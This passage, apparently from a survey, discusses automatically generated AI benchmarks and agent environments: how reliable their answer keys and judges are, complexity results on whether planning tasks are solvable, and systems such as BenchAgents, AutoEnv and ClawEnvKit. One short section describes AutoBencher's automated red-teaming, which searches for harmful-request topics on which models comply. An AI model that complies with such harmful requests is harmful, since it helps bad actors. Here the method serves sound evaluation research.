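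*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) provides direct evidence from image recognition. It examined the images that 66 classifiers got wrong. In the whole dataset, 11.1% of images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. People collected this dataset, but the same arithmetic applies when a language model makes the mistakes.

The problem may take another form in AutoBencher's safety tests. GPT-4 writes harmful requests, and AutoBencher searches for topics on which models comply most often. No reference work is needed because the correct response is always to refuse. The tested models complied with 38% of the requests, compared with 28% of those in HarmBench, an existing set.

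But many models will also comply with a request that is barely harmful, and the search cannot distinguish this from a successful attack. People rated 98.4% of the requests as carrying at least some risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, the median rating was only 2.5 for the set built against the safest models and 3 for the set built against weaker ones. Li and colleagues think that the safer models' weaknesses involve subtler harms. The search may also have drifted towards requests that a model could reasonably answer.

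### BenchAgents: a model that writes the generator

Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *BENCHAGENTS*, wanted to test tasks with many acceptable answers, where a stored key is not enough. They split the work among four agents, each of which is GPT-4o with its own instructions:

- The planning agent reads a description of the task. It lists the features that should vary, the constraints on a solution, the quality checks and the scoring rules.
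- The generation agent writes code that draws values for these features and constraints, and then turns each combination into a prompt.
- The verification agent writes the quality checks, some as programs and some as instructions for a language model.
- The evaluation agent writes the code or instructions that score the tested models' responses.

A developer reviews the plans and the code before they run. Butt and colleagues measured the developer's changes as the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the text. For a benchmark on scheduling meetings, the developer changed 34% of the plan for generating data, 41% of the plan for checking it and 34% of the checking code. For a benchmark on writing long texts, the figures were 2%, 15% and 5%. Butt and colleagues explain that programs for the calendar task had to express logical conditions exactly, so the developer had to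 intervene more. The checks that a program carries out, which are more dependable, therefore also took more human work.

### Checking a calendar by trying every slot

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-hour meeting of three people on a single day:

| Person | Free times |
|---|---|
| Ana | 9:00–12:00, 14:00–16:00 |
| Ben | 10:00–13:00, 14:30–17:00 |
| Chloe | 9:00–11:30, 14:00–17:00 |

A program can try every half-hour starting time. In 12 of the possible slots, at least one person is free for the whole hour. All three are free in four of them, which start at 10:00, 10:30, 14:30 and 15:00, so the problem is feasible.

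If a new rule also requires everyone to be free for 15 minutes before and after the meeting, none of the four slots works. Ben is busy just before 10:00 and just before 14:30, Chloe leaves at 11:30, and Ana leaves at 16:00. The program reports that the problem has no solution. If Chloe could stay until 11:45, the 10:30 slot would work.

Butt and colleagues use the same count to measure a problem's difficulty. Their measure, constrainedness, is the number of slots in which at least one person is free divided by the number of feasible slots. It is 12/4 = 3 for the original problem and 12/1 = 12 for the version with the buffer and Chloe's longer morning. GPT-4o's success rate fell as constrainedness rose.

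Enumeration is practical here because there are few slots to check. The benchmark's calendars cover at most seven days, between 6:00 and 20:00. Even with a possible start every 15 minutes, there are at most 392 slots, and a program can check all of them for ten people almost instantly.

The generation agent's code also chooses a meeting time first and then builds everyone's free times around it, which should guarantee a solution. But only 93% of the calendars passed the feasibility check, so the code evidently didn't always respect every constraint. The check could catch these failures because it was a separate calculation.

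### Where a language model has to do the checking

The long-text benchmark asks for pieces such as recipes, essays and technical reports that meet a list of constraints. A prompt may require certain content, forbid other content, fix the order of sections, or impose a condition such as including a counterargument if the essay is argumentative. No program can try all possible essays, so a language model judges whether the constraints are compatible. The model passed 73% of the prompts. Many of the prompts that failed had constraints on position and order that contradicted each other.

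To test the judge, Butt and colleagues had two people annotate 50 items from each benchmark, and counted an item as sound only if both approved it. These are the rates at which the judge's verdicts matched that standard:

| Check | Calendars | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is clear | 96% | 80% |
| It contains every constraint | 90% | 96% |
| Its values match the plan | 86% | 76% |
| The constraints are compatible | checked by program | 76% |

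Butt and colleagues call these checks reliable, but the last figure is weaker evidence of that than it seems. If people also found about 73% of the text prompts feasible, a judge that approved every prompt would be right about 73% of the time.

Scoring the finished texts raises the same difficulty. On 20 prompts, the judge agreed with people 90% of the time on position, 85% on required content, 80% on forbidden content and on order, 75% on conditions and 70% on constraints that apply repeatedly. If these errors were independent, all six verdicts on a text would be right only about 26% of the time. The overall verdict can still be right despite some errors, since a text that breaks two rules fails even if the judge detects only one. Still, small differences between models' scores on this benchmark don't mean much.

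### What BenchAgents found in 2024

Each of the two benchmarks has 2,000 prompts. Butt and colleagues used them to test seven leading models of the time: o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The results are dated, but they show what researchers can measure with a generator that has adjustable constraints.

The models satisfied many individual constraints, but most models' scores fell by nearly half when a response had to meet all of them. On calendars, o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drop, but it too struggled with the long texts.

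Most models also identified fewer than 40% of the calendars that had no solution, while o1-preview identified 70%. However, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 were the most likely to declare a solvable calendar impossible, so some of o1-preview's advantage may reflect a greater tendency to call calendars impossible. Butt and colleagues could detect these errors only because a program had established which calendars were solvable.

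### Question generators in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers began to compare language models as question writers. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write questions in computer science, medicine, mathematics and reasoning about other people's thoughts, with two more models joining for one set. A panel of at least ten models, including most of the writers, answered the questions. Automatic checks then removed questions that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or were impossible to score. The checks kept 14,893 of the 16,669 questions (89%). They removed 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's questions and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's.

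Models' skill at answering questions was only loosely related to their skill at writing them (a rank correlation of 0.37). Zheng and colleagues also found that models that wrote more broken questions tended to produce sets that separated strong models from weak ones less well (a correlation of −0.62). They warn of "difficulty-by-corruption", in which a test looks hard because it is faulty. The warning is sensible, but the correlation rests on six question-writing models and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures.

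The counts of surviving questions are more convincing. The checks removed 4.3% of the questions that the writers had labelled easiest and 19.9% of those labelled hardest. Of the questions requested as "adversarial", meaning that they target likely mistakes, 18.5% failed the checks, compared with 8.1% of standard questions. Asking a language model for harder questions therefore produces more broken ones, even before anybody selects the questions that other models miss.

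Models also have trouble writing questions at a chosen level of difficulty. *Ask-E* (2026) tests whether a model can write a question within a target range of difficulty. The best of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 44.9% of sessions.

Other benchmark builders have tried to get the answer right by working it out before they write the question. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, start from textbook chapters on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a chain of reasoning steps, each applying a concept from the chapter, and then writes a multiple-choice question that the chain solves. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps and the wrong options. The chain resembles DyVal's graphs, except that a second language model, rather than a program, confirms that each step is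 valid.

The method produced 1,854 questions for $515, or about 28 cents each. Experts solved a random sample of 202 questions and found three wrong answer keys (1.5%). They also solved 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had missed, and found two wrong keys (2.3%). Wrong keys were therefore only slightly more common among the hard questions, as the formula predicts when few keys are wrong to begin with and strong models still fail many questions whose keys are correct. The best model's error rate ranged from 28% to 50% across the three benchmarks.

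The experts needed about 24 minutes to check each question. At that rate, the whole collection would take more than 740 hours, so checking the questions takes far more work than writing them.

*Embodied-BenchClaw* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to questions about what robots, cars and drones see. Agents collect images and simulator records, and programs derive the answers from evidence such as the positions of objects. The tested model only answers questions and doesn't control a robot.

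Jiang and colleagues also had models answer without seeing the images, to find out whether the questions depend on them. On 5,000 questions about aerial views, the average score fell from 65.4% to 29.8%, slightly below random guessing. This test rules out questions that a model can answer from the wording alone, but it can't detect wrong answer keys. On questions that ask for a range, such as how many objects are visible, models that saw the images averaged only 32.1%, against 28% for guessing. The models may be bad at counting, or some of the answer keys may be wrong.

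### Which checks worked

Checks worked best when there were few possible answers or when there was code to run. A program could determine whether a calendar was feasible by trying every slot, and Python could calculate the answers to AutoBencher's mathematics questions. Islam and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions so that scoring would not need a language model.

In *BenchBench*, the checks removed 6.0% of single-answer multiple-choice questions, 14.8% of open-ended questions and 24.0% of questions that asked for a structured response such as a table. Some of the longer answers may have failed only because the scoring program could not handle them, but that is also a drawback of allowing a wider range of possible answers. When no program could do the checking, as with the long texts, builders relied on judges that were wrong in up to 30% of cases.

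Running code to check a generated problem does not catch every fault. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) uses language models to generate programming problems with test functions. Annotators, helped by another language model, judged 87.6% of the problems to be accurate. The most common fault was missing information. Some tests called functions or classes by names that were missing from the problem description, as in the SWE-bench Verified task with `get_annotation`. Running a known solution does not expose that kind of gap.

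## Why showing that an environment is solvable is harder than checking an answer

Anyone can check the answer to the delivery question by redoing the sum from the prompt. Showing that the parcel company's task is solvable is harder, because somebody has to show that an agent could find every fact it needs and complete the report within fifty actions.

Five premises support the claim that it is generally harder to show that an environment is solvable than to check an answer. First, an environment has more parts that can be wrong. Second, it is solvable only if a path to the goal exists. Third, a successful run is much better evidence about whether a path exists than a failed one. Fourth, the path may depend on knowledge that the agent can't get. Fifth, the path may end in any of many acceptable states. Each premise has exceptions, which narrow the claim considerably.

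### More parts can be wrong

Suppose a generator produces five parts for each task: the instruction, the files, the tools, the reference solution and the verifier. If each part is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

so 23% of the tasks have a fault. A question with only a prompt and an answer key would be sound about 90% of the time (0.95²). For 95% of the five-part tasks to be sound, each part would have to be right about 99% of the time.

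Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A generator that misreads the lateness rule may put the same mistake in the memo, the reference solution and the verifier. If all the errors fell on the same tasks, 95% of tasks would be sound, compared with only 75% if no task had more than one error. Errors that occur together spoil fewer tasks, but they are harder to find because the faulty parts are still consistent with one another.

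*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, yet 28 still needed repair. In 57% of those 28, the instruction and the verifier did not match. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, and 29% had problems such as too little memory or time. The shares add up to 129%, so some tasks had more than one kind of fault. If the three kinds had occurred independently across the 89 tasks, they would have affected 31 or 32 tasks, which is close to the actual 28 but slightly higher because the real faults overlapped more.

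A solvable task can become unsolvable when something outside it changes, such as when a software package is updated or a website disappears. On AssistantBench, a benchmark that uses the open web, Dong and colleagues traced 21.7% of the failures they examined to broken tasks, with causes such as search engines that no longer worked and pages that block automated visitors. DyVal's arithmetic questions can't break in this way, though questions about current events can go out of date. Tasks that were shown to be solvable therefore need to be rechecked. Buchanan and colleagues did this by rerunning the reference solutions, because the cheaper language models they used as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had changed.

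### Deciding whether a path exists

Calculating the delivery sum takes a fixed number of steps, but whether a task is solvable depends on all the sequences of actions an agent might try. Researchers in automated planning have studied how hard it is to find a sequence that works.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a very simple kind of world. Its state is a list of conditions, such as "the report is open", each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The goal is for certain conditions to be true and others to be false at the end. The planner knows the complete starting state, and nothing happens by chance.

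Bylander proved that even in this world, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally expect them to take exponential time in the worst case.

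Much of the difficulty comes from the number of states. An environment with n true-or-false conditions has 2^n possible states, so 30 conditions give more than a billion. The shortest plan can also be extremely long, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

Bylander's algorithm saves memory by splitting the plan in half. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state A to state B, it tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks whether N/2 steps are enough to get there from A and another N/2 are enough to get from there to B. It keeps halving until it reaches single actions, which it can check directly. A plan of a billion steps needs only about 30 rounds, so the computer has to remember few states at once. But it may have to try every state as the halfway point in every round, which takes far too long.

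To show that no planning method is likely to avoid this, Bylander translated the steps of a general computer with limited memory into planning actions. A method that solved every planning problem quickly could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. The result holds even when each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions.

Tighter restrictions can make planning easy, for example when actions have no preconditions. Planning is also easy in a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard planning puzzle, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

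The theorem rules out a fast program that can decide, for any generated world, whether its task is solvable. A typical office task may still be easy to check, because the theorem concerns the worst cases and builders can choose which tasks to create. Static questions can pose the same difficulty. If a question describes one of Bylander's worlds and asks whether a plan exists, its answer is just as hard to work out.

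### What hidden information adds

An agent usually sees only part of the state. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved how hard planning becomes in such worlds and set the result beside earlier ones:

| What the planner can observe | What it must achieve | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, and actions have certain effects | Reach the goal | PSPACE-complete |
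| Everything, but effects are uncertain | Reach the goal with certainty | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
| Nothing, and the state is uncertain | Reach the goal with certainty | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| Part of the state, and effects are uncertain | Reach the goal with certainty | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) |
| Nothing, and effects have probabilities | Succeed with at least a given probability | Undecidable |

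When part of the state is hidden, the planner must track every state the world might be in. Five true-or-false conditions give 32 possible states, but more than four billion possible sets of states. The plan also has to branch, because the best next action depends on what the agent finds.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that whether any plan exceeds a given probability of success is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. A longer plan may have a better chance of succeeding, and in general there is no length beyond which a search can safely stop.

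Benchmarks avoid this problem by limiting the number of steps. Rintanen notes that even an exponentially large limit on the length of a run makes solvability decidable again. With a limit of 50 actions and finitely many choices at each step, a program could in principle try every sequence. But 20 choices at each step would give about 10^65 sequences, far too many to try.

### A success is better evidence than a failure

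You can prove that a task is solvable by producing a solution. *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Röger, 2017) points out that it is easy to check that a sequence of actions solves a planning problem, but there is no equally simple way to check a report that the problem is unsolvable.

A short step limit makes a proposed solution quick to check. Finding a working sequence among 10^65 may take an enormous search, but checking one takes at most fifty actions and a run of the verifier. Without a limit, a plan could be too long to write down, let alone execute. Problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time belong to the class NP, which *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) describes as guessing an answer and then checking it.

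A failed run, by contrast, shows only that one attempt didn't work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, under strict security settings that restricted network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Only 50 of the stored reference solutions still worked. For 32 of the other 39 tasks, however, they wrote a new solution that obeyed the restrictions. They classed the last seven as impossible because the security policy forbade something the task itself required.

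Failure by many agents doesn't prove that an environment is unsolvable either. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses why agents fail, audited nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions. Anthropic's advice to suspect a task that a strong model fails a hundred times is still sensible, because suspicion requires less evidence than proof. But an agent that succeeds in 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing a hundred times in a row.

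Chance weakens the evidence from a success too. Littman and colleagues give the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging once and then building therefore succeeds with probability

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

A single successful run shows that the castle can be built, but gives little evidence of how reliable the plan is. In larger worlds with compact descriptions, calculating the exact probability that a given plan succeeds means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many possible histories. Littman and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for PP, a class of problems closely related to counting. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* gives a similar result for calculating the expected reward of a small strategy when part of the state is hidden.

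Builders can often run a solution many times and settle for an estimate of how often it works. In ClawEnvKit, Li and colleagues deliberately make 25% of the agent's calls to simulated services return errors. A script that needed ten successful calls and never retried would finish about 6% of the time, but one that retried failed calls could be quite dependable.

### A path that depends on a secret

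Suppose the parcel company keeps last quarter's deliveries in a locked archive. The generator chooses six random letters as the password, locks the archive and writes the password into the reference script. The script opens the archive and completes the report, and the verifier passes the run. But no file, message or tool available to the agent reveals the password. An agent allowed fifty guesses per run would open the archive in about one run in six million.

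As with the missing memo, the script contains a sequence of actions that works, but the agent has no way of knowing which sequence that is. Some sequence of keystrokes opens the archive for each possible password, but that doesn't mean one strategy works for all of them. If everything the agent can see is the same under two different passwords, it has no basis for choosing between them.

A builder can expose this fault by recreating the environment with a new password and rerunning the old script. A script that types the stored password will fail, but one that reads the password from the manager's mailbox will pass, as it should, because an agent could read it there too. The test only works for secrets that the builder thinks to vary, and a script might still pass by opening the right mailbox when nothing would lead an agent to look there.

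*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in training agents to copy an expert. One version of its example has four doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the other three, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. An expert who can see behind the doors always earns 2. A learner that copies the expert but can't see behind the doors learns to pick among the three at random, and averages −2/3. The expert's record proves that a reward of 2 is available, but the learner can't reliably get it.

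Hidden knowledge can also make a step limit unfair. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead. An expert who knows where the goal is needs 10 steps. An agent that tries the wrong end first walks 9 steps, sees that the goal isn't there and walks 19 steps to the other end, for a total of 28. A limit of one and a half times the expert's route would allow only 15 steps, so the agent could succeed only by guessing the right direction.

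Drawing on experience as a Terminal-Bench reviewer, Bercovich advises in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) that a reference solution should investigate before it acts. For example, a solution that repairs a fault should first run the commands that reveal it. A solution that skips this step may rely on something only the task's author knew. In a later essay, *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Bercovich attributes many tasks with this problem to authors who work with an AI and remove pieces of the solution without checking that an agent could reconstruct them.

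Some generators explicitly prohibit tasks that depend on hidden knowledge. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), which plans a solution before it builds the environment, requires that the task and the accessible parts of the environment together contain enough information to satisfy the verifier. ClawEnvKit also checks for scoring criteria that depend on inaccessible information, but relies on a single language model call for this judgement. That is weaker evidence than a working solution that uses only accessible information.

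### Many final states can be right

DyVal's arithmetic problem has one answer, 32, but an agent's task can end in many acceptable states. The agent may leave a temporary file behind, save the report at a different time or add a note about its calculation. If 20 such details can each take two values without affecting the result, there are more than a million acceptable final states, so a verifier can't rely on comparing the outcome with a single stored copy.

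A task with more acceptable endings is easier to solve, because the agent can reach any of them, but it is harder to check whether the task has been solved. The number of endings therefore matters more for the verifier than for whether a solution exists. The two are still connected, because an executed solution is convincing evidence that the task is solvable only if passing the verifier means that the instruction was fulfilled.

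Bercovich's guideline describes a task that required setting file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One group of tests checked whether the right people could perform them. Another inspected the permission settings directly, so it could reject an unusual configuration that worked. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, one verifier required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, although the original instruction hadn't mentioned this.

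Even a single number can have several defensible values. In AutoGym's main example, the agent must determine whether a manufacturer's metal suppliers in Asia and the Pacific are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The stored answer is no, because 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, short of the required 90%. The verifier accepts any figure within one percentage point of 81.25%, and it requires the agent to leave out eight further records that the company moved to another region during the quarter. A manager might reasonably count those records, which would put the share between 75% and 82.7%, depending on how many of the eight were on time. The suppliers would still miss the target, but the verifier could reject the manager's figure. Noronha and colleagues do check for other equally defensible outcomes, but this task may still have one.

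### Questions can be just as hard to check

Some answer keys are much harder to check than a delivery sum. The writer of a question about an open mathematical problem has to solve the problem to supply the key. A medical question may have several reasonable answers, and a long essay may need a judge. An agent task can be easier to check than these. If the task is to make a program run twice as fast, a builder can time a modified version. A question asking for the fastest possible version would be harder to check, because somebody would have to show that no faster version exists.

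*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults, which the paper defines as those that make a task unsolvable, in 20.6% of tasks involving agents or tools. The rate was lower in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), but about twice as high in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned scoring, such as unreliable judges.

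The auditor read the tasks without running them, so it probably missed more faults in environments than in questions. It also made mistakes. In a separate test that included records of agents' runs, 58% of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 closely matched problems that the maintainers had independently fixed, though some of the others were also real. Still, the agent benchmarks' fault rate is in the middle rather than the highest, which suggests that interaction is not the main cause of bad tasks.

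### Where the difficulty comes from

Some generated worlds are small enough for a program to search completely. In Thórisson and colleagues' 21-line environment, an agent has nine moves on each turn, so there are 4,782,969 sequences of seven moves. But they lead to at most 225 different positions, which a program can check almost instantly. Zhang and colleagues use programs to check whether an agent can reach the goals in AutoEnv's small worlds, much as BenchAgents checks every slot in a calendar.

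A solver can sometimes rule out every plan without trying each one. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents ask people for facts missing from a company's records, such as that its vans hold at most 60 crates. The test would not work if an agent could find the best plan without asking. Checking one stored plan would show only that this plan is not the best, whereas a solver can calculate a bound that rules out every plan an agent could make without asking. This works because each task is a small, exactly defined optimisation problem.

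Searching quickly becomes impractical as worlds get larger. A program that examines a million states per second would need about 18 minutes to check every combination of 30 true-or-false conditions. For 60 conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years.

Still, a builder can run a larger environment, which is an advantage over many questions. AutoGym calculates its stored answers by executing the planned solution on the finished data instead of relying on the language model's earlier numbers. A builder has no comparable way to check the answer to AutoBencher's question about the main advantage of Fordism. But running a solution only shows what happens in the environment, which may not match the instruction. In a manual check of 20 *ProbeAgent* environments, one had a wrong expected value and five others had an ambiguous output format. Because the sample is small, the true rate of either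 fault occurring could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) provides the clearest evidence that interaction itself is not the main difficulty. It covers problems in which a decision-maker repeatedly acts and the world changes, partly by chance. If the decision-maker always sees the state, a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, which includes a list of all the states. If part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps, although the kind of interaction is the same. Bylander's fully visible worlds are hard instead because a short description can stand for far too many states to list.

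A generator can avoid both difficulties by keeping its worlds small and showing the agent everything, and solvability is then no harder to check than many answer keys. It is harder to check in unrestricted worlds with hidden information, such as a realistic office or a large software project, because no program can search all of their states and a script that passes may have used information the agent could never learn. The most practical evidence that a task in such a world is solvable is a solution that runs from the starting state and gets every fact it needs through the agent's own tools.

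## Building the world the agent acts in

Before anyone can run a solution, there has to be a world to run it in. A generator could build the parcel company's computer in five ways:

- Write the whole world as a new program, with its own rules for what each action does.
- Put the company's records in a database and write mock services, small programs that imitate services such as email or delivery tracking.
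- Copy a real parcel company's website and put an invented database behind it.
- Install existing software in a container, a sealed-off package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.
- Have a language model play the part of the computer, making up the output of each command as the agent types it.

| Kind of world | Realism | Resetting | Repeatability | Can a verifier inspect the state? |
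|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program | Usually low, because the rules are simplified | Reload the starting state | High, if random choices use fixed seeds | Yes |
| Mock services with a database | Plausible records and tools, simplified behaviour | Restore the database | High, unless the services fail at random | Yes |
| Copied website | Looks real, but the copier has to guess the hidden behaviour | Restore the copy's database | High, if the reset brings back the same data | Yes |
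| Existing software in a container | High | Start a new container | High, until something it downloads changes | Usually, through files and tests |
| Language model as simulator | Can imitate almost anything, but may contradict itself | Start a new conversation | Low | No, there is only the transcript |

### New programs: AutoEnv and CodeGym

Zhang and colleagues designed AutoEnv to produce worlds with many different kinds of rules. It starts from a theme, which is a short idea for a world, and proceeds in five steps:

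1. A language model expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules, state and rewards.
2. The model converts the description into a specification, a structured file with set fields for the rules, the agent's observations, the wording on the screen and the way to generate levels.
3. A coding agent writes the program from the specification. It also writes a level generator and a validator, which checks the levels.
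4. The coding agent runs basic tests, reads any error messages and repairs the code, for up to 40 steps.
5. The finished world goes through three tests, for execution, level generation and reliability.

In the execution test, a simple agent plays for a few turns, and AutoEnv discards the world if the world crashes or hangs. Next, the level generator produces 15 levels, and the validator checks, for example, whether the goal is reachable. The world passes this stage if at least one level is valid. In the reliability test, two agents play the levels, one using GPT-4o-mini and the other the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently earns more reward, AutoEnv discards the world because its rewards seem close to random.

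Zhang and colleagues tried this on 100 themes, all written by a language model. A person reviewed 25 of them before the coding began. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of surviving worlds:

| Themes | Start | After execution | After level generation | After reliability | Overall yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 75 | 66 (88.0%) | 64 (97.0%) | 45 (70.3%) | 60% |
| Human review | 25 | 24 (96.0%) | 23 (95.8%) | 20 (87.0%) | 80% |
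| All | 100 | 90 (90.0%) | 87 (96.7%) | 65 (74.7%) | 65% |

The middle columns show the percentage of worlds that passed each test, out of those that reached it. Most of the worlds that failed did so at the reliability test, so code that runs and produces valid levels can still give rewards that don't reflect skill.

Human review seems to help, though with only 25 reviewed themes, chance alone would produce a gap this large slightly less than one time in ten. The reviewer points out vague or conflicting rules, and the language model rewrites the theme. One theme was a dream in which the agent moves through strange rooms to find a portal, and there "might be" a key. The revised version has exactly one key, a limit of 40 steps and a defined effect for each kind of room. It still contains a contradiction, because every room has at least one door, yet a run fails if the agent enters a room with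 no exits. The key appears in a random room, so the validator has to check that the agent can reach the key and then the portal.

The validator is a weak point because the same coding agent writes both it and the world. The validator also estimates the highest possible reward in each level, and agents sometimes beat that estimate, which gives them scores above 100%. A validator that misjudges the maximum reward could also be wrong about whether the goal is reachable.

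The reliability test cannot detect an unsolvable world either, because both models would score zero and neither would beat the other. Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the surviving worlds for a benchmark, leaving out those that seemed too easy or too hard. When they studied six of these more closely, every model and every learning method scored 0% on a memory-matching game. They describe the game as challenging, but an impossible game would produce the same scores.

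AutoEnv separates a world's rules from its wording, so a builder can change one without the other. Eight of the 36 worlds have deliberately misleading wording, such as poison that restores health. Models scored higher on these worlds (40.7%) than on the others (34.9%). But when Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording of ordinary worlds, scores fell by 68.8%. They conclude that the generator had probably built simpler rules for the misleading worlds. Asking a generator for a feature that makes a task harder can therefore produce an easier task.

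The reported cost of $4.12 per environment appears to be an average over all 100 themes, including the failures. If so, each surviving world cost about $6.34, excluding the reviewer's time. The worlds are small, with an average of 471 lines of code and six actions.

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from programming problems with working solutions. A language model breaks each solution into tools, and the agent has to solve the problem by calling them.

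In one example, the agent must find the number closest to K in a sorted list it cannot see. One tool reveals that the list has five entries and that K is 8. Another returns the entry at a given position. The agent looks up position 2 and gets 9, then position 0 and gets 2, then position 1 and gets 5. Since the list is sorted and 9 is closer to 8 than 5 is, the agent submits 9 and receives a reward of 1.

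Breaking up the solution can leave out a tool that the agent needs. To check for this, a language model writes ten programs that try to solve the problem using only the tools. Du and colleagues keep the environment if at least one program gives the right answer in every test case, and the test cases then become the starting states for agents. Using ten programs makes it less likely that a sound environment is discarded because the model programmed badly. If each program had a 20% chance of being correct, at least one of the ten would succeed about 89% of the time.

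This is better evidence than AutoEnv's validator provides, because a program has solved the task through the agent's tools. The evidence is slightly weaker than it could be because the model that writes the programs sees examples of the tools' output and the agents don't. Instructions can also remain ambiguous. If K were 7 in the example, 5 and 9 would be equally close, and the printed description doesn't specify which to submit.

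Du and colleagues then keep only tasks that take between 10 and 256 tool calls, come from environments with at least four tools, and are solved by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in no more than one of four attempts. Their own example is too small to qualify. This leaves about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks. Solving a task takes 44 steps on average, but looking up numbers in a hidden list is very different from preparing a company's quarterly report.

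### Mock services: Agent World Model and ClawEnvKit

A database makes it easier to build an environment like the parcel company. If an agent changes a delivery record, every later query returns the new version. The database can also enforce rules, such as rejecting a delivery for a customer who doesn't exist.

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build 1,000 worlds with 10,000 tasks. Their system, Agent World Model, starts from the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 invents similar scenarios, such as online shops and travel services, and the system filters out near-duplicates and scenarios that don't need a database.

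GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario before it builds the world. The tasks determine which tables the database needs, what sample records to put in them and which tools to provide. GPT-5 writes the code for the tools, and for each task it writes a program that compares the database before and after an agent's run. If any code fails to run, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

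These worlds are much larger than AutoEnv's. On average, each has 35 tools, 18.5 database tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code. But each has only 129 records on average, or about seven per table, whereas a real parcel company would have many thousands of deliveries. An agent can often read a whole table at once, so the tasks don't test whether it can find what it needs in a large database.

Even when the tasks are written first, the world doesn't always contain what they require. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 100 of the worlds. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74% of them and Claude in 83%. Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs, but GPT-5.1 judged that bugs made 14.0% of the tasks impossible, and Claude put the figure at 11.5%. For EnvScaler, a rival generator, the figures were 57.1% and 46.8%.

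Code can run without errors and still be wrong. When Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator instead of GPT-5, the share of worlds whose code ran successfully rose from 86.8% to 99.0%, but the share with bugs also rose, from 83% to 89%. A tool that looks up the wrong customer, for example, produces no error message, so the repair loop cannot catch it.

ClawEnvKit, by Li and colleagues, mostly reuses mock services instead of writing new ones for every world. It generates tasks for OpenClaw and similar agents that handle a user's email, calendar and files. Its first 15 services, which include email, a calendar and a customer database, came from an existing benchmark, Claw-Eval.

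ClawEnvKit has three parts. Suppose a user asks for tasks about scheduling a meeting and notifying the people invited.

- The parser picks the services, here the calendar and email, and splits the request into actions, objects and constraints. One action is creating a calendar event, and a constraint might be that the agent must not delete existing events.
- The generator writes the instruction, chooses the tools, fills the services with data and sets the scoring rules. If the request needs a service that doesn't exist yet, the generator writes one and asks the user to confirm it.
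- The validator checks the format, the coverage of the request and whether the task is feasible. If a check fails, ClawEnvKit generates the task again, up to three times.

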